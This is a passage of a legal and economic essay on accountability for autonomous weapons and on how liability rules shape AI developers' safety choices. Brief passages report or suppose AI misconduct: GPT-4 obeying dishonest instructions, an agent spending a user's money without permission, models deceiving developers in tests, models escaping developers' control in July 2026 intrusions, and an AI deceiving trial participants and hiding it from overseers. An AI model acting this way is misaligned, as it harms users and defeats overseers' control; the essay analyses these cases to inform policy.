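In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all usually escape liability for what a fully autonomous weapon did. Criminal law would require intent or a subordinate's crime, and the immunity that American law gives the military and its contractors would obstruct civil suits. They therefore called for a ban. The legal analysis is mostly persuasive, but it supports a ban only if no other kind of accountability is good enough.

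In 2021, James Kraska proposed a broader idea, "command accountability." According to Spadaro, it includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army can reprimand a commander or remove her from command without proving that anyone committed a war crime. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Investigators found that the crew had not known it was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none.

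This kind of discipline suits a careless commander better than a conviction for somebody else's crime. It also applies whether the weapon was a gunship or a robot. But the army judges its own officers, often in private, so the victims' relatives may never learn what anyone did wrong.

### The commander as perpetrator

If the robot is just a weapon, perhaps the colonel attacked the farmers herself, as a sniper does when he fires a rifle. She would then be the perpetrator, and the prosecution would not need to prove that a subordinate committed the crime.

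The prosecution would need to prove the commander's state of mind. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person is normally guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. She intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". A commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians clearly meets this test. But Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander who sends a weapon into a complex, changing environment, where it selects its own targets, usually neither intends a war crime nor knows that one will occur.

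Knowingly accepting a risk to civilians is probably not enough for a conviction at the ICC, because the court's 2012 *Lubanga* judgment read Article 30 of its statute as excluding recklessness. In 2021 Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined whether the war crime of attacking civilians could still cover people who take such risks with autonomous weapons. It might, because Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and other courts have been less strict. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. A national court that followed *Galić* could convict an officer whom the ICC would have to acquit.

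Suppose the colonel was told before the mission that the robot had a 5% misidentification rate. A second colonel sent out the same robot but was told nothing.

The first colonel's position depends on what the 5% figure measures. If 5% of the vehicles the robot attacks are civilian, any single attack will probably hit a proper target, but she should expect five mistakes over 100 attacks. Like the delivery firm that expects injuries every year, she can be almost certain that civilians will die. But a general who orders 100 careful air strikes may be just as certain of that, and neither officer is making civilians the object of an attack. A better charge might be launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian losses clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, because this charge takes the attack's purpose into account.

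The figure might instead mean that the robot mistakes 5% of *civilian* vehicles for military ones. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road, of which only 20 are military. The robot attacks all 20, plus 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles, so 71% of its attacks hit civilians. A colonel who understood this and sent the robot anyway could hardly deny knowing that it would hit civilians in the ordinary course of events, but one who took "5%" in the first sense might honestly deny it.

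The second colonel has a good defence if she is charged as the perpetrator, because she didn't know of any particular danger. Article 28 would let a court convict her for what she should have known, but only if a subordinate had committed a crime. The law thus treats the officer who received the test results more harshly than the one who never asked for them. The second colonel may be just as much to blame morally. The 1977 protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and asking how often the robot makes mistakes is surely feasible. Her army could discipline her for neglecting that duty. If she did ask and the testing staff withheld the figure, they are to blame instead.

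### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The battery's crew relied on software to identify targets and had very little time to question it, although the Patriot was not a learning system.

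In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply, probably because of a power failure in the aircraft's equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

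Many of the causes went back to earlier decisions. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have focused on the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so other units could not give the crew a wider picture of the airspace.

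None of this amounted to a war crime, since the crew believed they were shooting at a missile and the men they killed were allies, not civilians. A public explanation and a set of recommendations followed, and nobody is known to have faced criminal charges. By Kiener's standard, the British authorities did a fair amount to answer for the deaths, though Americans had made the decisions about the Patriot's software and training. The inquiry's findings look like a case of many hands, with several modest failures and no obvious culprit, even though the software followed rules that people had written.

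Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the Tornado shootdown, senior commanders could have foreseen that kind of mistake. If anyone deserved more blame for the second shootdown than for the first, it was probably someone who could have changed how the batteries operated, not the crew who had a minute to decide.

### When the state pays

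A state can owe reparation for its army's conduct even if no one is guilty of a crime. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for breaches of its international obligations by its organs, including its armed forces. The Hague Convention of 1907 required a warring state to pay compensation, where the case demanded it, for violations by members of its armed forces. It makes no difference that an autonomous weapon lacks a mind, because the army chose to use it.

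But if the colonel took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable, her state may not have violated the law of war, and the farmer's family would then have no legal claim. Even a good claim would be hard to bring, because states are generally immune from suits in other countries' courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany kept this immunity in Italy even for Nazi war crimes. The family would usually need its own government to take up the case.

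Governments sometimes compensate victims without admitting legal liability, as the United States did after its warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. The families had waited almost eight years, and the payment depended on a settlement between two hostile governments.

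The law professor Rebecca Crootof wants to make such payments a legal duty. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that commanders, programmers and manufacturers are directly liable under criminal law only if they wilfully contributed to a crime, which requires intent or recklessness. She therefore proposes a category of "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which the state would have to compensate the victims even if no individual was guilty. In 2022 she extended the idea to harm that civilians suffer from lawful attacks.

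The extension matters to the farmer's family because the attack that killed him may have been a lawful mistake. Courts would also not have to stretch the definition of a war crime to compensate a victim. A state that deploys robots gains the military advantage and decides how much to test them, so it is fair for the state to bear the cost of their errors.

The main difficulty is getting states to agree to pay. Those that expect to use autonomous weapons most have the least reason to accept the duty, and a state that must pay for every mistaken strike has a new reason to deny that a strike was its own. The family also would not learn from compensation who was responsible for the deaths or why they happened, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. A war torts scheme would need to require an investigation as well as a payment.

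### Accountability in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty's group of governmental experts, provides that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability in line with their existing obligations, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command.

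This rules out blaming the robot, much as California's AB 316 does in civil cases. It does not create a new offence, and under existing law the colonel's mistaken attack may not be a crime. The draft's practical measures would probably do more. Under these, states should train personnel to understand what a weapon can and cannot do in the circumstances where they expect to use it, and must have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law. With proper training, the second colonel would know the error rate, as the first did, and could no longer plead ignorance of it.

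The group's final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that this could cover a loose network in which different sensors and programs contribute to each attack. It may be impossible to say in advance which of them make up the weapon, and it could be just as hard to say which officer commands it.

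The provisions on accountability were still in the draft a day before adoption. In the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Armenia welcomed the chair's retention of human responsibility and a responsible human chain of command. Other safeguards were removed on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that they removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably.

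Removing those requirements makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, even if the language on accountability stays. A commander can fairly be held responsible for a risk she understood, but nobody can tell her the error rate of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Turkey also put on record, in a United Nations transcript, its view that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control.

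The campaign group Stop Killer Robots maintains in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. That goes too far. An officer can be to blame for launching a weapon precisely because she knew nobody could control it. But responsibility is much easier to assign for an attack that somebody reviewed.

A prohibition could make the colonel's state of mind easier to prove. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. It describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before a weapon strikes it. Pickup trucks are not military by nature, so the colonel would have broken the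 rule as soon as she sent the robot after them. If her country made this a crime, a prosecutor would only have to prove that she deliberately used the robot against a forbidden type of target, not that she meant to kill farmers.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, despite its omissions. The decision on negotiations fell to the convention's review conference in November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. But the conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

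Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Russia objected to the word "negotiate". By the morning of 21 November, states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding or what it would contain. The United States and Russia can each veto any later move towards binding rules in that forum.

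For now, an American officer faces more risk from her own army's rules than from a treaty. Those rules are changing too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which provides for human judgement in their use, be updated within 90 days. According to 谭, the government had not published a new version by late September.

Governments that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention had produced only weak restrictions. The landmine treaty requires its members to criminalize violations, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

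## How liability rules change what developers build

A developer that expects to pay for its robots' accidents has a reason to prevent them. Even someone who thinks nobody deserves blame for what a learning system does can care about liability rules, because they can make future accidents less likely. But some rules do this better than others, and a badly chosen one can lead a developer to drop a precaution that would have saved more than it cost.

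### The cheapest avoider

Economists who study accident law usually want to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. More spending makes accidents rarer, but at some point another dollar of precautions prevents less than a dollar of harm.

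A simple way to apply this idea, which Shavell traces to early work by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place the loss on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. For the delivery robot, this is rarely the pedestrian, who can do little about a robot that veers. If robots keep bumping into children outside a school, the delivery firm can change the route at almost no cost, while the developer might need months of new recordings to fix the problem. If robots get lost in front of mirrored shopfronts all over the country, the developer can fix the software once for every firm that uses it.

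As Shavell notes, the test assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Often it is best for both to take precautions. If the developer pays for every collision outside the school, the delivery firm has less reason to change its route.

Under the test associated with *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972), a court only has to decide who was in the best position to work out which precautions were worthwhile and act on the answer. The test's great advantage is that the court doesn't have to evaluate the precautions itself. This suits learning systems, because a developer knows far better than a judge what another month of training would achieve.

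### Two precautions under four rules

Suppose the developer plans to sell a small batch of delivery robots. Without precautions, there is a 4% chance that one of them will injure somebody as badly as the pedestrian was injured, at a loss of $1 million. Testing costs $10,000 and cuts the chance to 2%. Testing plus a reliable stop control costs $18,000 and cuts it to 1%. The last four rows of the table show the developer's expected cost, including precautions.

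| | Neither | Testing only | Testing and stop control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Expected loss from accidents | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $40,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Strict liability | $40,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Negligence, if courts demand both | $40,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Negligence, if courts check only testing | $40,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
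| Developer bears a third of the loss | $13,333 | $16,667 | $21,333 |

Both precautions are worth taking. The stop control adds $8,000 to the cost of testing and prevents another $10,000 of expected harm, so it also passes Learned Hand's test from *United States v. Carroll Towing*.

Under full strict liability, the developer bears everyone's combined costs, so it takes both precautions. It also takes both under negligence if courts require both, because it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, which leaves the remaining risk with the pedestrian.

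Under strict liability, however, a court needs to know only what harm the robot caused, while under negligence it must also know which precautions were worthwhile and whether the developer took them. Suppose a court can read the developer's test reports but cannot tell whether a stop control would have worked reliably. If it asks only about testing, the developer will leave out the stop control and save $8,000, and the chance of an injury will double. Shavell's example of care that courts can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, it might be how attentively staff read the records of test runs.

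Causation rules can have the same effect, as in the skipped-trial case. The stop control would prevent only half of the accidents that remain after testing, so the pedestrian's claim could fail even in a court that requires both precautions.

A developer that bears only a third of the loss takes neither precaution. The same is true if it owes the full amount but only one victim in three wins a case. Testing saves the developer money only if it bears more than half of the loss, and the stop control only if it bears more than 80%. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, but punitive damages raised the total Tesla owed above the whole compensatory loss.

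If the delivery firm bears the other two thirds, the market may solve the problem. The two precautions save the firm $20,000 in expected liability, so it should be willing to pay up to $20,000 more for robots that have them. The developer would need only $8,000 more, because the precautions cost it $18,000 and save it $10,000 in liability. This works only if the delivery firm can tell a reliable stop control from an unreliable one. If the pedestrian bears the other two thirds, nobody will pay the developer to make her safer.

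### How often to use a robot

So far the developer has chosen only how much care to take. Accidents also depend on how much someone does a risky thing, which economists call the activity level. For a driver, care includes keeping to a sensible speed, and the activity level is the number of miles driven.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence law does little to limit how often people do risky things. A driver who takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so she may drive on a whim even if the trip is worth less to her than the risk it creates for pedestrians. Similarly, careful taxi drivers don't have to pay for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the cost of injuries and people take fewer rides.

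Suppose the delivery firm could run a second batch of robots, with both precautions, and earn $6,000 after all its own costs. The robots would cause an expected $10,000 of harm. Under negligence the firm would run them and keep the $6,000, while pedestrians bore the $10,000. If it had to pay for the harm, directly or through the price of the robots, it would not run them.

Under strict liability, a victim who can count on compensation has less reason to avoid danger. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm and how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentives about care and activity. A legislator therefore has to decide whose activity matters more. For delivery robots this choice seems easy, because a city can give up some deliveries more readily than its residents can give up walking.

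The comparison is harder if robots replace something more dangerous. Suppose couriers in some city injure two people in every million trips, neither through carelessness, while robots injure one. A firm that is strictly liable for robots but liable for couriers only when they are careless would pay for the robots' one injury and for neither of the couriers' two. The firm would then have a financial reason to keep the couriers. One solution is to make firms strictly liable for both.

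### Shavell on cars that crash into each other

Shavell (2019) argues in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* that strict liability for manufacturers would achieve much less if every car drove itself. His model covers only crashes between two vehicles. Suppose two strangers' cars collide and each person loses $25,000, for a total loss of $50,000. Without liability, each bears their own $25,000 loss. If each has to compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each still ends up losing $25,000.

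Making the manufacturers pay doesn't help. They pass the cost on to their customers, which in Shavell's model they do through a fee for each mile driven. The customers recover their own losses from the other car's manufacturer, so Ann and Bob still each bear $25,000 per crash.

This affects which cars people buy. Suppose Ann could spend another $1,000 on a safer car that would prevent an average of 0.025 crashes. The extra safety is worth $1,250 to her and Bob together (0.025 × $50,000) but only $625 to her alone, so she buys the cheaper car. Because buyers like Ann won't pay for the safer car, manufacturers have no reason to build it.

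Shavell would make each manufacturer pay damages to the state. Ann would then bear her own $25,000 loss and, through the mileage fee, the $25,000 her manufacturer paid for Bob's loss. The safer car would save her $1,250, so she would buy it. She would also have a reason to drive less.

Shavell's argument doesn't apply to the pedestrian. Ordinary strict liability fails in his model because the same people pay for accidents and receive compensation for them. The pedestrian doesn't own a robot, so her compensation doesn't offset what the developer or its customers pay. Owing her the $1 million already gives the developer the right incentive. If the developer paid the state instead, she would have to rely on her own insurance. Shavell's rule would make more sense for a collision between two firms' robots.

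### Residual liability for manufacturers

Another objection to paying the state is that victims who get no money have no reason to sue (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021, *Liability for robots II*). The state would have to learn about accidents in some other way, which may be easy when two cars crash on a public road but would be much harder when an AI agent quietly corrupts someone's records.

They propose a rule called manufacturer residual liability. If only the operator or only the victim was negligent, the negligent party bears the loss. If both were negligent, one or both of them bear it, depending on which version of the rule a country adopts. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. Under this rule the careful delivery firm would owe the pedestrian nothing, and the developer would owe her the full $1 million without any argument about alternative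 designs.

The purpose is to encourage research, which courts are bad at judging. A judge can tell whether an operator ignored a warning light, but would struggle to tell whether a manufacturer should have discovered a safer algorithm. In the model, doubling research spending halves the expected harm, other things being equal. Suppose $5 million of research leaves $20 million of expected harm, $10 million leaves $10 million, and $20 million leaves $5 million. Research and harm together total $25 million, $20 million and $25 million, so a manufacturer that pays for the harm will spend $10 million on research, while one that pays for none of it will spend as little as it can.

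The rule also influences operators if the manufacturer can measure how much they use its robots and charge them for the risk. Guerra and colleagues think this is a good reason to place liability on the manufacturer first. The manufacturer can pass its costs on to operators through fees, but an operator who had to pay for accidents would find it hard to make a manufacturer do more research. A manufacturer might also lease its robots rather than sell them, so that it could withdraw old and dangerous ones.

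One weakness of this rule is that a manufacturer pays nothing when the operator was negligent. Operators in the model know what the law requires and do it, but real operators get distracted, as George McGee did when he dropped his phone. If this rule had replaced products liability, McGee's negligence might have freed Tesla from all liability, and carmakers would have less reason to design for drivers who stop paying attention. Guerra and colleagues would keep ordinary products liability for robots that malfunction, but a system that works as designed and fails to allow for human inattention has not malfunctioned in their sense. Manufacturers should still bear part of the loss when they could have foreseen the operator's mistake and guarded against it.

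The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to build good logs into their robots, because they can escape liability by proving the operator's negligence. Guerra and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, but manufacturers would also choose what to log. They would be more eager to record that an operator ignored a warning than that the robot had given many false warnings that morning.

Guerra and colleagues exclude robots with no human operator, because there would be nobody for the rule to encourage to take care. The natural extension for those robots is strict liability for the manufacturer.

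### What users ask machines to do

A usage fee gives users a reason to use a machine less but doesn't affect what they tell it to do. An experiment on cheating suggests these instructions can matter a great deal.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Nils Köbis and colleagues described 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports the results. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the roll themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine.

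| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving a machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player's data to train it on | About half |
| By setting a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without having to ask for it. In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. When the instructions clearly called for complete dishonesty, human agents obeyed 42% of the time in the die-roll task, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). In a game about reporting taxable income, the figures were 26% and 61%.

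Suppose the delivery robot had a similar scale, from "safest" to "fastest", and a manager at the delivery firm set it to "fastest". If the developer had to pay for every collision, the manager would have no reason to choose a safer setting. The firm should therefore bear part of the loss. The customer could not change the setting, so making her pay would not make the robot safer.

However, the firm should not bear the whole loss. In the experiment, about three quarters of participants were honest when the interface required them to spell out rules, but only about one in seven were when it had them set a goal. A developer can change an interface once for all its users and can also train a model to refuse plainly dishonest requests. Anat Lior similarly argued in an interview with Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or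 deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

Sometimes the deployer can most easily prevent the harm. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was a user instruction that explicitly forbade cheating in the task at hand. A firm that runs thousands of similar tasks can write such an instruction once, though the researchers doubt it would work reliably at scale. A retired man who asks an assistant to renew his insurance can't be expected to think of every dishonest thing it might do. He should be liable if he asked it to lie, but not merely because he asked for the lowest price.

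The experiments show that people give worse instructions when they can keep them vague. But participants were cheating for small sums and had no victim to compensate, so the results can't tell us how much liability would improve those instructions.

### Evidence from medical devices

A common objection to strict rules is that they will stop firms from developing useful products. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from medical devices, which, like learning systems, are complex, useful and occasionally dangerous.

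In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with the implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. Suppliers of silicone faced similar suits over breast implants. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, including for devices such as heart valves that had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

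Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on inventions by comparing US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They used applications from 1985 to 1995 and excluded jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also declined relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall significantly, because implants were a small part of their business.

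Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. Their estimate does not subtract any benefit from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress exempted raw-material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Something similar could happen with AI, which Galasso and Luo mention as a likely setting. A company that licenses a general navigation model to hundreds of customers might refuse to supply small robot makers if one collision could cost it more than it earns from their licences. But copying the 1998 exemption would be a mistake. DuPont sold a raw material and left the testing to the implant makers, whereas the developer of a navigation model decides how it behaves and can retrain it. An exemption could therefore protect the company that can prevent accidents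 at the lowest cost.

Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major case, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the affected category. Other firms in the same category cut back about half as much. New products in other categories did not decline, and the affected categories recovered soon after the litigation ended.

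The lawsuits also seem to have made devices safer. Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported deaths and injuries, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. Firms filed more safety-related patents during the cases. Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so some of the decline in reports could be due to less use.

Two older studies, which Galasso and Luo summarise, also suggest that liability does not always discourage research. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, although this was only a correlation. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell when states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy devices that prevented injuries.

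These studies suggest that liability can delay a product but also push its makers to improve its safety, and that it does the most damage when it drives away a supplier with little to gain from the market. The studies are only a rough guide to AI, partly because American regulators review many medical devices before they go on sale.

### Whether liability produces aligned systems

An aligned system pursues the goals people intended, and a controllable one lets people stop or correct it. Liability encourages developers to build both, but only to the extent that doing so prevents harm that someone can prove and recover money for. The stop control in the robot example is worth buying because it prevents expensive injuries, even though it does not change the robot's learned behaviour.

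A developer may pay no damages for a badly aligned system if the system does little or no harm. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, although the same failure could have caused a much larger loss. And if a model deceives its developer during a test and does no damage, no outsider has a claim, however worrying the behaviour is.

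Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about the risks of AI than regulators do, which often favours liability. The second and third considerations favour regulation when a harm could bankrupt the developer, or when a dangerous tendency has not yet hurt anybody. For example, a regulator could require a developer to investigate deception in tests before anyone is harmed.

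Liability can even discourage a developer from learning about risks. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden fault, and such a fault would have a 20% chance of causing a $1 million injury. The expected loss is $20,000. An investigation costing $2,000 would reveal any fault, and a repair would cost $5,000, so investigating and making any needed repair would cost $2,500 on average. A strictly liable developer would investigate because this is less than the expected loss. A developer liable only for faults it knew about could avoid both the $2,500 and the liability by not investigating.

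Ordinary negligence law reduces this problem, because a court can decide that a careful developer would have looked. Strict liability reduces it further, because the developer owes compensation whether or not it knew about the danger. Neither rule removes the problem completely, because punitive damages and criminal charges often depend on what a company knew. A manager might therefore still prefer not to have a report on file.

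A developer that knows about a problem may want to keep quiet about it. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let makers of certain medical devices report problems in a database that it did not publish. That database received 5.8 million reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. Galasso and Luo found that only public reports made lawsuits more likely. They saw no sign in the data that firms were using the unpublished database to conceal serious incidents, and people in the industry told them that firms used it for convenience. Still, the finding shows that disclosure can increase a firm's legal risk. The California Attorney General's complaint, for instance, relies partly on what OpenAI has admitted about losing control of its agents.

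Fixing a fault can also create legal risk, because some American states let claimants use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. A developer that follows this advice might leave a dangerous model in use for longer.

Haykel discusses offering developers immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure, on the theory that companies will be more open if what they disclose can't be used against them in court. This might produce better information, but it would deprive victims of compensation and remove the financial pressure to act on what the audits found. A narrower protection seems better. American law already keeps the reports of federal accident investigators out of suits for damages, while leaving victims free to sue using other evidence. Legislators could treat reports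 of near misses the same way.

Rules that divide a loss according to fault also give developers an incentive to find a human to share the fault. Suppose the developer spends $4,000 on an app that lets customers watch their robot and press a button to stop it. The terms of service require customers to watch until their dinner arrives. None of them do, so the app prevents no accidents, but courts assign two thirds of every loss to the inattentive customer. Because the developer now bears only a third of the loss, it drops both of its real precautions. Its expected costs fall from $28,000 to $17,333 ($4,000 for the app and $13,333 for accidents), while the chance of a serious injury rises from 1% to 4%.

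The customer has become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the pedestrian may never collect the customer's share. A court can prevent this by asking whether an ordinary customer would realistically have stopped the robot in time. If not, the developer should bear the customer's share as well, which would make the reliable stop control worth its $8,000 cost again.

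## Harms too large for any defendant to pay

A court can order a developer to pay for an entire loss, but it can't collect money the developer doesn't have. Suppose the robot's developer is a start-up with assets of $300,000 and no insurance. In the earlier example, the developer took both precautions under strict liability because a serious injury would have cost it $1 million. Now a serious injury can cost it at most $300,000, since it would then be bankrupt. Its expected cost is $12,000 with no precautions (4% of $300,000), $16,000 with testing, and $21,000 with testing and a stop control. It therefore takes neither precaution, and the chance of a serious injury is 4% instead of 1%.

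Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes, even if it isn't poor. A developer with $600,000 would bear only 60% of a $1 million loss, so it would test its robots but leave out the stop control. Once a loss exceeds everything the developer owns, an accident ten times worse would cost it nothing more.

Even the largest AI companies are judgment-proof against a big enough disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Suppose a lab worth $200 billion could spend $5 million to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so the precaution is worth taking. But the lab can lose only $200 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million,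 and it saves money by doing nothing. Friedman adds that labs are racing one another, so each fears that spending on safety will let a rival get ahead.

After such a disaster, everyone might agree on who was to blame. Courts could find the lab liable and might even convict its managers, but most victims would get little or nothing. The prospect of paying damages would also have done too little to prevent the harm.

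### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. He was still defending that combination in February 2026, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

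Suppose a lab that runs powerful agents without a monitor has a 1% chance of causing an accident it can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss it can't. The expected unpayable loss is $10 million. A court can make the lab pay only if the payable accident happens, so it should add $1 billion in damages to each such accident ($10 million ÷ 0.01). The lab then expects to pay an extra $10 million, as it would if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

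*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for each claimant's share of the extra damages:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected unpayable harm, C_P is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total payable harm that the defendant's conduct was expected to cause. If the lab's accident does $50 million of harm to a single company, C_T is $500,000 (1% of $50 million), and the company gets $1 billion ($10 million × 100). The last term compares elasticities, which measure how closely the claimant's risk and the catastrophic risk move together. If precautions that halve a claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Claimants therefore get more when the risk of their injuries was more closely linked to the catastrophic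 risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected unpayable loss is $2 billion, and Weil would give each participant an extra $20 million. This sum is right only if a payable accident was certain. If its chance was 10%, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk, and the award should have been ten times as large. The formula avoids this mistake as long as C_T is the harm expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the mistake back.

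American law would have to change before courts could do any of this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks claimants could seldom prove. His award is also 200 times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy due process. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't override the Court's limit on the size of awards, because that limit is constitutional.

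The claimant must also have a valid underlying claim. The July 2026 intrusions look like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, since the models did limited damage after escaping their developers' control. But if a court rejected a victim's claim because its losses were purely financial, there would be no award to add the extra damages to.

### Estimating the odds

A court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Experts could easily disagree over whether the chance of the $1 trillion loss was 1 in a million, which would call for $100 million in extra damages, or 1 in 10,000, which would call for $10 billion.

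Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. Adding up the expected harm across the list gives a lower bound on the total, because the list will miss some possibilities. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable person would have concluded when the developer trained or released the system, not what people learned from the accident.

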